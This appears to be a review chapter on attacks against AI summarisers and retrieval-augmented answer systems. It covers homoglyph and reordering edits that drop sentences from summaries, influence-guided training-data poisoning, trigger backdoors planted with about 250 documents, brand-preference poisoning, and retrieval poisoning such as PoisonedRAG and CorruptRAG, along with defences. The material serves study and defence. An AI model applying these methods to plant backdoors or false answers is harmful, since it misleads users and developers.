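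Multiplying the exposure from one study by the uptake from another can give a wrong estimate, because the two may be related. A forum thread is more likely to be retrieved when few other pages address the question, and the model then also has less evidence against it. A test that surrounds the thread with ten good pages would underestimate uptake in those cases.

Studies also differ in where exposure ends and uptake begins. Zhang and colleagues count exposure once the search returns the altered text to the agent, even if the agent later trims it. Counting only text that remains after trimming would lower exposure and raise uptake, but their product would stay the same.

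The short formula does not apply to omissions, where the attacker may succeed by keeping an honest page away from the model. It also fails for real companies, which an answer may name without an attack. Suppose a model already names a provider in 20% of answers, and an attack reaches 60% of answers and raises the rate in those to 50%. The overall rate is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, of which the attack added only 0.18. Tang and colleagues found that eight AI systems named the network's clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for leading brands in the same categories. Those clients are real brands, and nobody knows how often the systems would have named them without the paid articles, so the 52% shows an association with the campaign but does not measure its effect.

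## What happens to a summary when its first document is altered?

In experiments on multi-document summarisers, Thota and Nilizadeh altered the first document in each set and measured how often its opening sentences disappeared from the summary. The results therefore concern keeping text out of a summary rather than inserting it.

### Why the opening matters

Summarisers tend to rely on the first sentences of a document, which is called lead bias. They may also give more weight to the documents that come first in the input, which is called document-order bias. Some researchers use "lead bias" for both.

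Relying on the opening is often sensible, since news reporters, for example, put the main facts first. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether models do this more than people. They searched the source for the two-word phrases in each summary, using six models and ten collections of texts. In most collections, human-written summaries favoured the beginning, but the models' summaries took a much larger share of their phrases from the first fifth of the source. When the researchers looked only at text that fitted into a model's input, the summaries drew most on the first and last tenths.

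The two biases give an attacker different opportunities. Anyone who can edit a whole page can choose where on it a sentence goes, but the search system decides where the page appears in the input. Someone who adds a comment at the bottom of a forum thread controls neither position.

### Eleven alterations

Thota and Nilizadeh altered the first two or three sentences of the first document. For the smallest edits, they first summarised the original documents, then altered only those of the opening's most distinctive words that also appeared in the summary. An attacker would therefore need to run the summariser, or something similar, before editing the page.

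They tried eleven alterations at four levels:

- Characters: insert a letter, delete one, swap two, or replace one with a homoglyph (a character that looks almost the same but has a different computer code).
- Words: delete a word, replace it with a synonym, or rewrite it in lookalike characters.
- Sentences: paraphrase a sentence, rewrite it in lookalike characters, or move it to the end of the document.
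- Documents: move the first document to the end of the set.

Some edits were less subtle than these descriptions suggest. In one of the paper's examples of synonym replacement, a court "hearing" becomes a "listening", which most readers would notice.

The documents came from two collections, Multi-News and Multi-XScience. The researchers used 2,000 samples from each, and each sample was a set of two or three documents. Multi-News pairs news articles about an event with a summary written by editors. Multi-XScience contains abstracts of scientific papers, and each set combined one paper's abstract with those of one or two papers it cites.

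They tested three older summarisers (BART, T5 and Pegasus), which they first trained further on these collections, and three chatbots (GPT-3.5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro). The score was the share of summaries that still contained the opening sentences:

$$\text{inclusion} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

Here *N* is the number of document sets, and $m_i$ is 1 if the altered sentences are missing from summary *i* and 0 if they are present. A lower score means a more successful attack.

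### What disappeared

The table gives the inclusion rate on Multi-News, in percent, for one older summariser and the three chatbots.

| Alteration | BART | GPT-3.5 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| Letter inserted | 18.8 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| Word deleted | 23.2 | 78.5 | 80.1 | 76.0 |
| Word replaced with a synonym | 36.2 | 87.3 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| Word in lookalike characters | 16.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 | 32.9 |
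| Sentence paraphrased | 13.8 | 83.5 | 87.9 | 75.8 |
| Sentence moved to end of document | 20.2 | 28.7 | 34.6 | 16.4 |
| First document moved to end of set | 10.9 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 11.9 |

(The paper's text and its table disagree about which sentence-level edit produced which of BART's figures. These are the table's.)

BART's inclusion rate fell sharply after every kind of edit, even the addition of a single letter. The rates for T5 and Pegasus fell almost as much. Ordinary typing errors lowered the chatbots' rates by at most about two percentage points.

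Lookalike characters were much more damaging. They probably work because a model receives text as numbered fragments, and an unfamiliar character breaks a common word into fragments that were rare in its training data. A person reading the page would see almost nothing wrong. The edit was somewhat less damaging on the scientific abstracts, with rates of 57.9% for GPT-3.5, 70.3% for Claude and 40.4% for Gemini.

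In one of the paper's examples, a news story from the World Cup in Russia, the city of Samara asked residents to shower in pairs to save water for visiting fans. The original summary began with that request. After the researchers replaced the word "save" with a lookalike, the new summary left out the request and reported only that the water authorities had increased supplies and that visitors were adding to demand. This was accurate, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect anything was missing.

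### How far to trust the figures

Thota and Nilizadeh checked whether the altered sentences were "present" in the summary but did not explain how close a match had to be. A model that corrected a misspelling or reworded a sentence might therefore have been marked as dropping it. But the chatbots' results suggest that the check allowed for some rewording, since their scores barely changed after typing errors and stayed above 75% after paraphrasing.

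The results for lookalike letters are harder to interpret. If a chatbot restored the normal letters, software comparing the summary with the altered page would count the two spellings as different words. BART's results also look suspicious, because a fluent paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning and position, so it is hard to see why BART's summaries should omit it more often than a sentence with a missing word.

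The figures for moving a whole document probably overstate how much information was lost. Articles about the same event often open with the same fact. When the first article is moved to the end, the summariser may take that fact from the article that is now first. The summary then still contains the fact, even though the original sentence is gone.

The researchers edited only openings, so the experiment also doesn't show that coming first made the altered sentences vulnerable. A misspelled sentence halfway down might drop out just as often.

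To move a document, an attacker has to change the page's rank, which requires influence over the search and can't be done by editing text. Moving a sentence within a page is much easier. A wiki editor could do it without changing a word, and other editors might take it for harmless tidying, yet this kind of move lowered GPT-3.5's inclusion rate from 92.7% to 28.7%. In a system that cuts off long inputs, as STORM does, a sentence far enough down might not reach the model.

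These limits matter for the paper's scenario, in which an attacker hides a fabricated story from fact-checkers. The small edits are realistic because the attacker writes the story and can alter any word in it. However, the experiments tested edits only to the first document in a set of two or three, and the attacker cannot choose the order in which a fact-checker's software processes the articles. The false claim might also appear later in the story or in another outlet's copy, and each mention would need its own edits.

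Someone could also use the method against an honest page. Suppose a wiki's article on an internet provider mentions a strict data cap, and an editor sympathetic to the company rewrites that line in lookalike characters. Readers would still see the warning, but an AI answer system might leave it out. The system would be less likely to omit it if a user asked directly about data caps.

### Order effects in newer models

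The chatbots in these experiments are now several generations old. Later studies found that document order usually matters less than it did, though it still has an effect. Those studies did not repeat the edits with misspellings and lookalike characters, so they don't show whether current models would still drop the altered sentences.

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on the same two collections in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*. They placed the most important documents first, in the middle or last, and measured how much of each summary the sources supported. On Multi-News, the scores were 90.0, 89.0 and 90.6, so the order made almost no difference. On Multi-XScience, they were 67.6, 62.1 and 68.2, clearly lowest when the most important documents were in the middle.

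In a third collection, with 100 documents per set, the score was 62.7 when the important documents came first and 84.6 when they came last. An attacker's document may therefore have more influence at the end of a very long input. However, Wan and colleagues measured accuracy, and a summary can be accurate while ignoring most of its sources.

They also had models summarise one document and then update the summary with each new one, similar to how some research agents keep notes. This made the summaries less accurate overall. The models tended either to keep what they had already written or to focus on the latest document, so the first and last documents still had an advantage.

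In Ma's test of news overviews, the first article had a small advantage even though the model was instructed to represent all sides fairly. Neither the second nor the third article had an advantage over the other.

When models only have to find an answer, document order affects newer models much less than it affected older chatbots. Li and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 percentage points of accuracy when the relevant document was in the middle of the input, far more than the newer models they tested. Some large models were more sensitive to order in other languages than in English. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy, for example, varied by 6.2 points in Arabic.

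They also examined 65 questions on which a version of DeepSeek that reasons at length did better than the ordinary version. On 38% of them, the ordinary version had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting information in its documents. Longer reasoning may therefore help when a planted page contradicts an honest one, although this test included no planted pages.

The improvement doesn't extend to every current model. In *BERAG* (2026), a study of systems that use 20 documents to answer questions about images, the ordinary Qwen3-VL model still did much better when the right document was among the first four. The study's new method scores the same wherever that document appears, because it ignores document order.

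Position also affects how much harm a misleading passage does. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, one passage containing the answer and four harmless ones. Its accuracy was between 79.0% and 82.7%, depending on where the passage with the answer came. They then replaced one harmless passage with a distracting one, which looked relevant but did not contain the answer. Accuracy fell to between 71.5% and 73.2% when the distracting passage came last, and fell slightly less when it was in the middle.

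The order of the passages hardly mattered when the researchers took them from a real search. They arranged the top five results in five different ways, two of them designed around the model's preferred positions, and none did significantly better than a random shuffle. They attribute this to the search ranking both useful and distracting passages highly, so any order that favours one also favours the other. A planted page that ranks well would usually have legitimate pages near it, which would also benefit from a good position.

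Lead bias can also arise during retrieval, before the model sees any text. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) describes a test of different retrievers with the same answering model. Accuracy depended on where the answer appeared in a passage, and the pattern varied with how the retriever was trained. Training on a balanced mix of positions reduced this sensitivity by 77% to 84%. If a retriever favours openings, a claim at the top of a page would be more likely to reach the model, as well as to be used in the summary.

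### Order and citations

A document's position seems to affect which sources a model cites, and in what order, more than rewriting its text does. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) moved randomly chosen documents to the front of GPT-4o-mini's input. For shopping questions with ten products, the model then cited the moved document 2.77 places earlier on average, compared with 0.36 places earlier for the best rewriting method. For news questions, which the researchers built from Multi-News with about eight articles each, moving a document to the front gained 0.70 places and rewriting gained nothing.

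The effect is extreme when sources differ little in other ways. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, gave six models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of nearly identical product reviews. For all six, the first citation was almost always to the review presented first. The authors work for Sprinklr, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and a system with only two sources is artificial. A survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), nevertheless names position as one of the two most robust influences on citation, along with relevance, but it bases its claim about position on these two experiments.

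A more realistic test found a much weaker effect. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) had a GPT-5.4 agent run its own searches for 129 everyday questions. The agent cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a list of results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But search engines rank better pages higher, so this gap does not measure the effect of position alone.

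To test the effect of position alone, the researchers found 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact, swapped the two pages in the saved search results, and had the model write the answer again. Pages were cited 7.9 percentage points more often when placed above their competitor, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a second set of 56 pairs, the difference was zero. Many of the swaps moved a page only one or two places. A larger move, such as from fifth to first, might matter more, but the few swaps that large gave inconsistent results.

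Part of the disagreement may come from how many sources each system cited. In Vishwakarma and colleagues' test, 86% of answers cited a single address, so they had to leave out at least one of the two pages. Selvam and Ghosh's agent typically cited six different pages, so it could include both pages in a pair. An attacker whose page outranks an equally relevant honest page would therefore gain most from a system that cites only one or two sources.

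## What if the summariser's training data is poisoned instead?

Training-data poisoning changes the model itself, unlike the edits described so far, which change what a trained model reads. Thota and Nilizadeh tested this attack on the three older summarisers, BART, T5 and Pegasus. Each training example paired a set of documents with a summary. The researchers used influence functions to choose which summaries to replace with misleading ones, and left the documents unchanged.

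### Influence functions

The direct way to measure how one training example affects a model is to retrain the model without it, but testing 2,000 examples this way would mean training 2,000 models. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a study of toxic language in models, explains that influence functions avoid this retraining by estimating how the trained model would change if an example counted for slightly more or less.

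Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, which measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts the summary in example *z*. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all *N* examples as low as possible. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, set out what happens when one example, $z_i$, gets a small extra weight ε. The best parameters become

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L(z_j,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_i,\theta)\right].$$

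At the minimum, the slope of this total is zero. For it to stay at zero as ε grows, the parameters must move at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta).$$

The gradient, $\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$, gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average loss curves. Where it curves sharply, the other examples hold the parameters in place and the push moves them only a little. Where it is nearly flat, the same push moves them a long way. Multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian makes this adjustment. To find the effect on some behaviour *f*, such as the probability of a particular summary, one more gradient is needed:

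$$I_f(z_i) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta).$$

Suppose the model is a single number fitted to ten ratings, and the loss for each rating is half its squared distance from that number. The best fit is the mean, say 4, and the Hessian is 1. For a rating of 9, the gradient is 4 − 9 = −5, so the fitted number rises at a rate of 5 per unit of weight added to that rating. Counting the rating twice adds a weight of 1/10, which gives a predicted mean of 4.5, close to the true mean of 49/11, or about 4.45.

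The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a summariser with 400 million parameters it has 1.6 × 10¹⁷ entries and is far too large to store, let alone invert. DataInf, the approximation that inspired Thota and Nilizadeh's method, replaces the full inverse with a formula that a computer can work out one layer of the model at a time. In a later paper on defences, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) report that it handles a model of that size in under an hour on one graphics processor.

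### Reversed and toxic summaries

Thota and Nilizadeh first trained each summariser on 2,000 clean examples from Multi-News or Multi-XScience. They ranked the examples by influence, replaced the summaries of the most influential ones and trained the model again. They poisoned between 50 and 1,000 examples, or 2.5% to 50% of the set.

In one version, GPT-3.5 rewrote the summaries to reverse their sentiment. In the other, toxic remarks were added by GPT-2, which could do this because it lacked the safeguards of newer models. To score the results, the researchers matched each sentence of a new summary to one in the source and used a classifier to check whether the sentiment had flipped.

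Reversed summaries had only a slight effect when they made up 5% of the training set, but at 30% they strongly skewed all three models. Toxic summaries flipped sentiment less often and had a noticeable effect only above 15%, probably because the toxic text came at the end and left the rest of the summary intact. Above that share, the models' own summaries had average toxicity scores of 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

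The researchers also used one model to choose the examples and trained a different model on the poisoned set. The table gives the percentage of summaries with flipped sentiment.

| Poison | Collection | Chosen with | Trained | 10% poisoned | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Multi-News | BART | T5 | 23.5 | 80.4 | 88.5 | 93.5 |
| Reversed | Multi-News | T5 | BART | 58.5 | 70.6 | 86.5 | 90.5 |
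| Reversed | Multi-XScience | BART | T5 | 8.7 | 58.5 | 76.5 | 86.5 |
| Toxic | Multi-News | BART | T5 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 38.5 | 78.5 |

An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which of these models the victim will train. But influence functions may contribute little to the transfer. A model trained on hundreds of reversed summaries might learn to reverse sentiment regardless of how the attacker chose the examples, and the paper doesn't test randomly chosen ones for comparison.

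Later studies disagree about how much it helps to choose influential training examples. Luo and colleagues changed 2.5% of the training examples for four models to try to make the models decline unanswerable questions more or less often. Deleting influential examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, but rewriting the responses in them changed behaviour much more than rewriting those in random examples. This supports Thota and Nilizadeh's approach of rewriting summaries.

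Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, found a smaller benefit. When they planted hidden behaviours in Llama-3-8B, selecting examples with a standard influence-function method succeeded 30% of the time on average, against 24% for random selection. The method failed completely on one of the three tasks. Influence functions score each example separately, but several high-scoring examples may all teach the model the same thing.

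Poisoning also made the summarisers more likely to copy sentences from their sources instead of composing new ones. BART began to do this when 7.5% of the examples were poisoned, and T5 and Pegasus did at 10%. Thota and Nilizadeh do not establish the cause. One possibility is that copying a sentence and negating it is an easy way to imitate a reversed summary. In one of their examples, a story about stolen rare books became a summary in which the thieves had not stolen the books, had not cut holes in the roof and had not used ropes.

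### Who could carry this out?

An attacker has to supply 400 of the 2,000 training examples to poison 20% of the set. Someone could do this by publishing a poisoned dataset and waiting for a developer to train on it. A company that builds its own summariser from a small public collection is a plausible victim, but it would probably notice if anyone read a few summaries like the one about the books.

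*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that an ordinary web user has no access to this stage of training. But the user may be able to affect pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of web text.

The experiments also don't show whether the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples or their number. If it depends on the share, an attacker who needs 30% of the full Multi-News training set of 44,972 examples would have to poison about 13,500. If it depends on the number, the 600 that worked in the small set might still be enough.

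### The 250-document result

Some poisoning attacks try to create a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested such attacks in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

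The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

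The number 250 comes from tests of one simple behaviour, so it is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that commercial models receive. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. Muhamed and colleagues held the number of poisoned examples fixed and saw success range from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used, so tests with randomly chosen poison may understate the danger.

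General damage to a model does depend on the poisoned share of its training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. This decline was roughly proportional to a power of the corrupted share.

### Backdoors and changed beliefs

Planting a backdoor in a model is probably easier than changing a fact it has learned. The trigger is usually rare, so nothing in the clean data teaches the model to respond to it differently. But someone who wants a model to give the wrong capital of France has to outweigh every document that gives the right one. Thota and Nilizadeh's attack has no trigger, so each clean example works against it.

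Backdoors are also harder to detect, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees normal behaviour. A changed belief is easier to catch because it shows up in answers to ordinary questions. That also makes it more useful to someone trying to influence the public, since users would rarely type an odd trigger phrase by chance. In an AI answer system, an attacker might put the trigger on a web page for the model to read, though none of these studies tested that.

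Some triggers are ordinary requests. Muhamed and colleagues trained a shopping agent to buy one expensive item whenever a user asked for sneakers, which is close to what a dishonest advertiser might want.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether planted text changes a model's preferences. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing a small amount of planted material that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring the planted brand. When 0.001% of the text was planted, the largest model did so 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without planted text.

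Here too, the amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the training data. The smallest model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, 0.01% of its data, and its brand preference rose by 9.5 percentage points. A model eleven times larger was trained on about 284,000, only 0.001% of its data, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. But models trained without the planted text had almost no preference between the brands, so there was little to overcome. Changing a model's answer about a well-documented fact might take far more planted text.

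Most of the effect disappeared when Graf and colleagues trained the models to act as assistants. At a share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. When the planted text was not laid out as a labelled dialogue or question and answer, the two largest models kept almost none of it. Commercial models are larger still, by a wide margin, and receive more of this training, so a few hundred planted comments would probably not change which brand they recommend.

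Graf and colleagues also estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. Of those comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the remainder passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying these gives

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them, and real sites may block more of them. Other developers' filters may also be stricter than the open ones the researchers used.

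### Detecting and repairing a poisoned summariser

Defenders can use influence functions too. The first defence in Thota and Nilizadeh's *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* is for developers who still have the training data. It trains a model on the suspect data, ranks every example by its influence on 1,000 clean documents and selects the top 20% for checking. Software then looks for reversed sentiment, toxic language, factual errors and biased descriptions of social groups. An example that fails any check counts as poisoned.

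To repair the model, the defence reverses the usual direction of training. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each example, whereas this step, called gradient-ascent unlearning, raises it on the poisoned ones:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\sum_{i}\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)$$

The sum runs over a small batch of flagged examples, and α sets the size of each step. The process takes at most 50 small steps and stops early if summary quality on clean documents falls below 95% of its original level.

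Thota and Nilizadeh tested nine models on six collections. With 10% of the training data poisoned, 92.6% of the flagged examples were poisoned, and the repair removed the unwanted behaviour in 85.3% of cases. The quality of clean summaries barely changed, and the models largely stopped copying.

Some of the detection figures are inconsistent. For reversed summaries in BART's training data, 86% of the poisoned examples were in the top 20%, yet the paper reports that the defence found 93% of them. Only the top 20% are checked, so the defence cannot have found more than 86%. If the 93% refers to the poisoned examples that were checked, the defence found about 80% overall. The cut-off also limits detection when poisoning is heavy. If half the examples are poisoned, the top 20% can contain at most 40% of the poisoned ones.

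Unlearning saves little time for the smaller summarisers. Both methods depend on finding the poisoned examples first, and ranking the examples took 14 minutes. Unlearning then took another 14 minutes, while retraining without the poisoned examples took 18 and removed the unwanted behaviour completely. Unlearning was therefore about four minutes faster but gave a worse result. It makes more sense for larger models, where it took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours.

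A second defence needs only the finished model. It alters the opening sentences of test documents, using the same kinds of edits as the 2024 attacks, and measures how many more of those sentences the model then leaves out:

$$\text{SAP} = \frac{\text{exclusion after edits} - \text{exclusion before}}{\text{exclusion before}}$$

Clean models scored 3.0 on average and models with 10% poisoned data scored above 8, so a threshold of 7.5 separated the two groups without error. However, exclusion cannot exceed 100%, so a model that leaves out more than about 12% of unedited openings can never reach 7.5, however badly poisoned it is. In the 2024 experiments, the clean versions of all three summarisers left out more than that, so the threshold may not work for every model.

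An attacker who knows about the first defence can also spread the poison across examples with high, medium and low influence. This cut the reported detection rate for poisoned examples from 90.4% to 73.8%, though the second defence still flagged the models. Unlearning requires access to the model's parameters and training data, so a company that uses a closed model through an API could use only the second defence.

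## How few planted documents can change the answer to one question?

An attacker who poisons a system's sources needs much less material than one who poisons its training data. Souly and colleagues used 250 training documents to plant one simple backdoor. Zou and colleagues changed the answers to chosen questions by adding five short texts per question to collections of millions of texts, and later researchers did it with one text per question. In all of these experiments, the attacker can add text to the collection and knows the question in advance. The success rate depends heavily on how many genuine passages reach the model alongside the planted ones.

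### What a planted text has to do

Zou and colleagues released their attack, PoisonedRAG, in 2024 and presented it at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, in August 2025. They set it up as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks *M* questions and chooses a wrong answer $a_i$ for each question $Q_i$. In the notation used earlier for retrieval and generation, without the reranker, the attacker looks for the set of planted texts Γ that maximises

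$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\,G(Q_i,\,R_k(Q_i,\,D\cup\Gamma))=a_i\,\big].$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the system gives the attacker's answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the whole expression is the attack's success rate. The attacker adds the planted texts to the legitimate collection *D*, and the retriever picks the best *k* texts from the combined set.

The attacker can't solve this directly because they can't see the collection or the inside of the model. Zou and colleagues therefore derived two conditions for each planted text. The retrieval condition is that the text is among the *k* that the retriever returns for the question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when that text is all it reads. These conditions roughly match exposure and uptake, although real uptake is harder because other passages usually influence the answer too.

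The conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question would match it perfectly but would give the model no answer. Each planted text therefore has two parts, one of which is a passage of about 30 words, written by a language model, that asserts the wrong answer. The attacker tests the passage on a model and asks for a new one if it fails. GPT-4 needed fewer than three attempts per text on average.

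The other part is an opening designed for the retriever, which turns each question and each text into a list of numbers called an embedding and ranks the texts by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever simply uses the question as the opening, since nothing resembles a question more closely than itself. An attacker who has a copy of the retriever can calculate a better opening:

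$$S=\arg\max_{S'}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\ f_T(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

Here *I* is the passage with the wrong answer, ⊕ joins two pieces of text, and $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the parts of the retriever that compute embeddings for questions and texts. The resulting openings are often gibberish to a human reader.

On one collection, planted texts that opened with the question and then gave a false passage produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The retriever always returned texts that contained only the question, but these succeeded just 3% of the time. False passages without the question succeeded 69% of the time, because the retriever missed about half of them.

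### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three standard collections. Natural Questions and HotpotQA contain 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO contains 8.8 million from web pages. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question, then planted five texts supporting it. For each question, the system gave the model the five best-matching texts. They tested eight models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and five open models from the LLaMA-2 and Vicuna families.

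Attackers with no knowledge of the retriever succeeded 88% to 99% of the time, depending on the model and collection. Those with full access to it succeeded 74% to 99% of the time, so access added little. A larger collection did not protect against the attack. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, attackers without access to the retriever still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

Planted texts filled most of the model's input, whatever the collection's size. On average, they took 4.8 of the five places on Natural Questions, all five on HotpotQA and about 4.5 on MS-MARCO. Because the input usually contained almost nothing else, these results mainly show that the model will follow its input over what it learned in training. RAG is designed to make it do this when the input is reliable.

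When GPT-4 rephrased the questions after the texts were planted, the version of the attack that didn't use the retriever still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time. But real search tools can change the wording much more than GPT-4 did, as Chen and Koudas found with ChatGPT.

The scoring slightly overstates the attack's success because it counted any response that contained the attacker's answer. By this measure, the attack succeeded against GPT-4 on 97% of Natural Questions items, while people who read the responses put the figure at 92%. Some planted passages presented their claim as true in an alternate universe. GPT-4 repeated one such claim about a composer, mentioned the alternate universe, and then named the real composer.

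Other users would have little chance of noticing the attack. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. The retriever returned a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. (With access to the retriever, the attack changed 0.4%.)

More elaborate systems did somewhat better. Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess retrieved passages before relying on them, gave the attacker's answer 73% to 87% of the time when the attacker did not know the retriever. A simple agent that wrote its own searches gave it 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. The researchers don't explain the agent's lower figures. One likely reason is that its searches differed from the user's question, so planted texts that opened with that question matched them less closely.

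### When honest passages compete

The attack is easy when planted texts fill all five passages given to the model, because every passage then supports the attacker's answer. If only one is planted, some of the other four may give the right answer, and the attack then works only if the model follows one source over several. Zou and colleagues measured the difference by fixing how many of the five passages were planted. The table gives the success rate with PaLM 2, in percent, for an attacker who does not know the retriever.

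| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54 | 44 |
| 2 | 76 | 64 | 65 |
| 3 | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| 4 | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

One planted text is about half as effective as five, even though it makes up only a fifth of the input. If the model simply followed the majority, one text out of five would rarely change the answer, but the other four passages do not all give the right one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied deep-research agents, checked this for 50 of the Natural Questions in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. For most questions, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant, and only a few questions had four. There may therefore be only one or two honest passages that address the question alongside a single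 planted text, and sometimes none.

Some of the questions were also easy targets. Even without an attack, PaLM 2 correctly answered only 70% of the questions from Natural Questions, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS-MARCO. On the rest, the planted text may have been the only passage with a clear answer.

Retrieving more passages weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. With 50 passages instead of five, the five planted texts made up about a tenth of the model's input, and on HotpotQA the attack still succeeded 41% of the time. An AI answer system that reads 20 or 30 pages would be harder to manipulate than most of these test systems, but a handful of planted pages might still be enough for some questions.

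### One document that disputes the others

A PoisonedRAG text states the wrong answer without mentioning the correct one. Zhang and colleagues designed their attack, CorruptRAG, to work with a single planted text even when the system also retrieves legitimate ones. The planted text describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the attacker's answer as the newer finding. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer, which is rarely difficult. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as a more natural passage so that it can also affect answers to related questions.

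Both versions were tested on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, using the same three collections and five retrieved passages. One text per question succeeded 84% to 98% of the time. The success rate was 52% to 83% for a single PoisonedRAG text written without knowledge of the retriever, and 64% to 95% for a text that ordered the model to give the wrong answer.

CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of five. A harder test strengthened the honest side by supplying more correct information. On Natural Questions, this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14% but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. A text that explains why the other sources are wrong seems to survive being outnumbered much better than one that merely contradicts them. (Why models find some sources more convincing than others is the subject of the next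 section.)

*ToxicRAG* extends the idea into a short story of up to 220 words. The story says the old answer was once correct, describes invented events that changed it, and attributes the new answer to a list of institutions. The researchers tested the attack on four small Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO. The rival attacks were also limited to one document, and the best of them scored 0 to 11 percentage points lower.

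Those leads are too small to show that the story format works better. The researchers ran each attack once, and different attacks may have faced different questions. In a separate comparison of retrievers, they ran ToxicRAG on Natural Questions again, apparently with the same settings, and Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's answer 71% of the time instead of 88%. That 17-point gap is larger than any of ToxicRAG's leads.

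The collections were also tiny. The Natural Questions test placed 100 planted documents, one for each question, among only 115 to 127 honest passages. Nearly half of the collection was therefore false, as were 47% of the passages the model received. The planted documents probably did no harm to the answers to other questions, but a full collection would have supplied more honest passages on each subject.

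The MS-MARCO test was more realistic, with 9,139 honest passages. The retriever returned a planted document for only 66% of questions, yet the attack succeeded on more than 60%. When the retriever did return one, the model apparently gave the planted answer more than nine times in ten, so most of the failures happened at the search stage.
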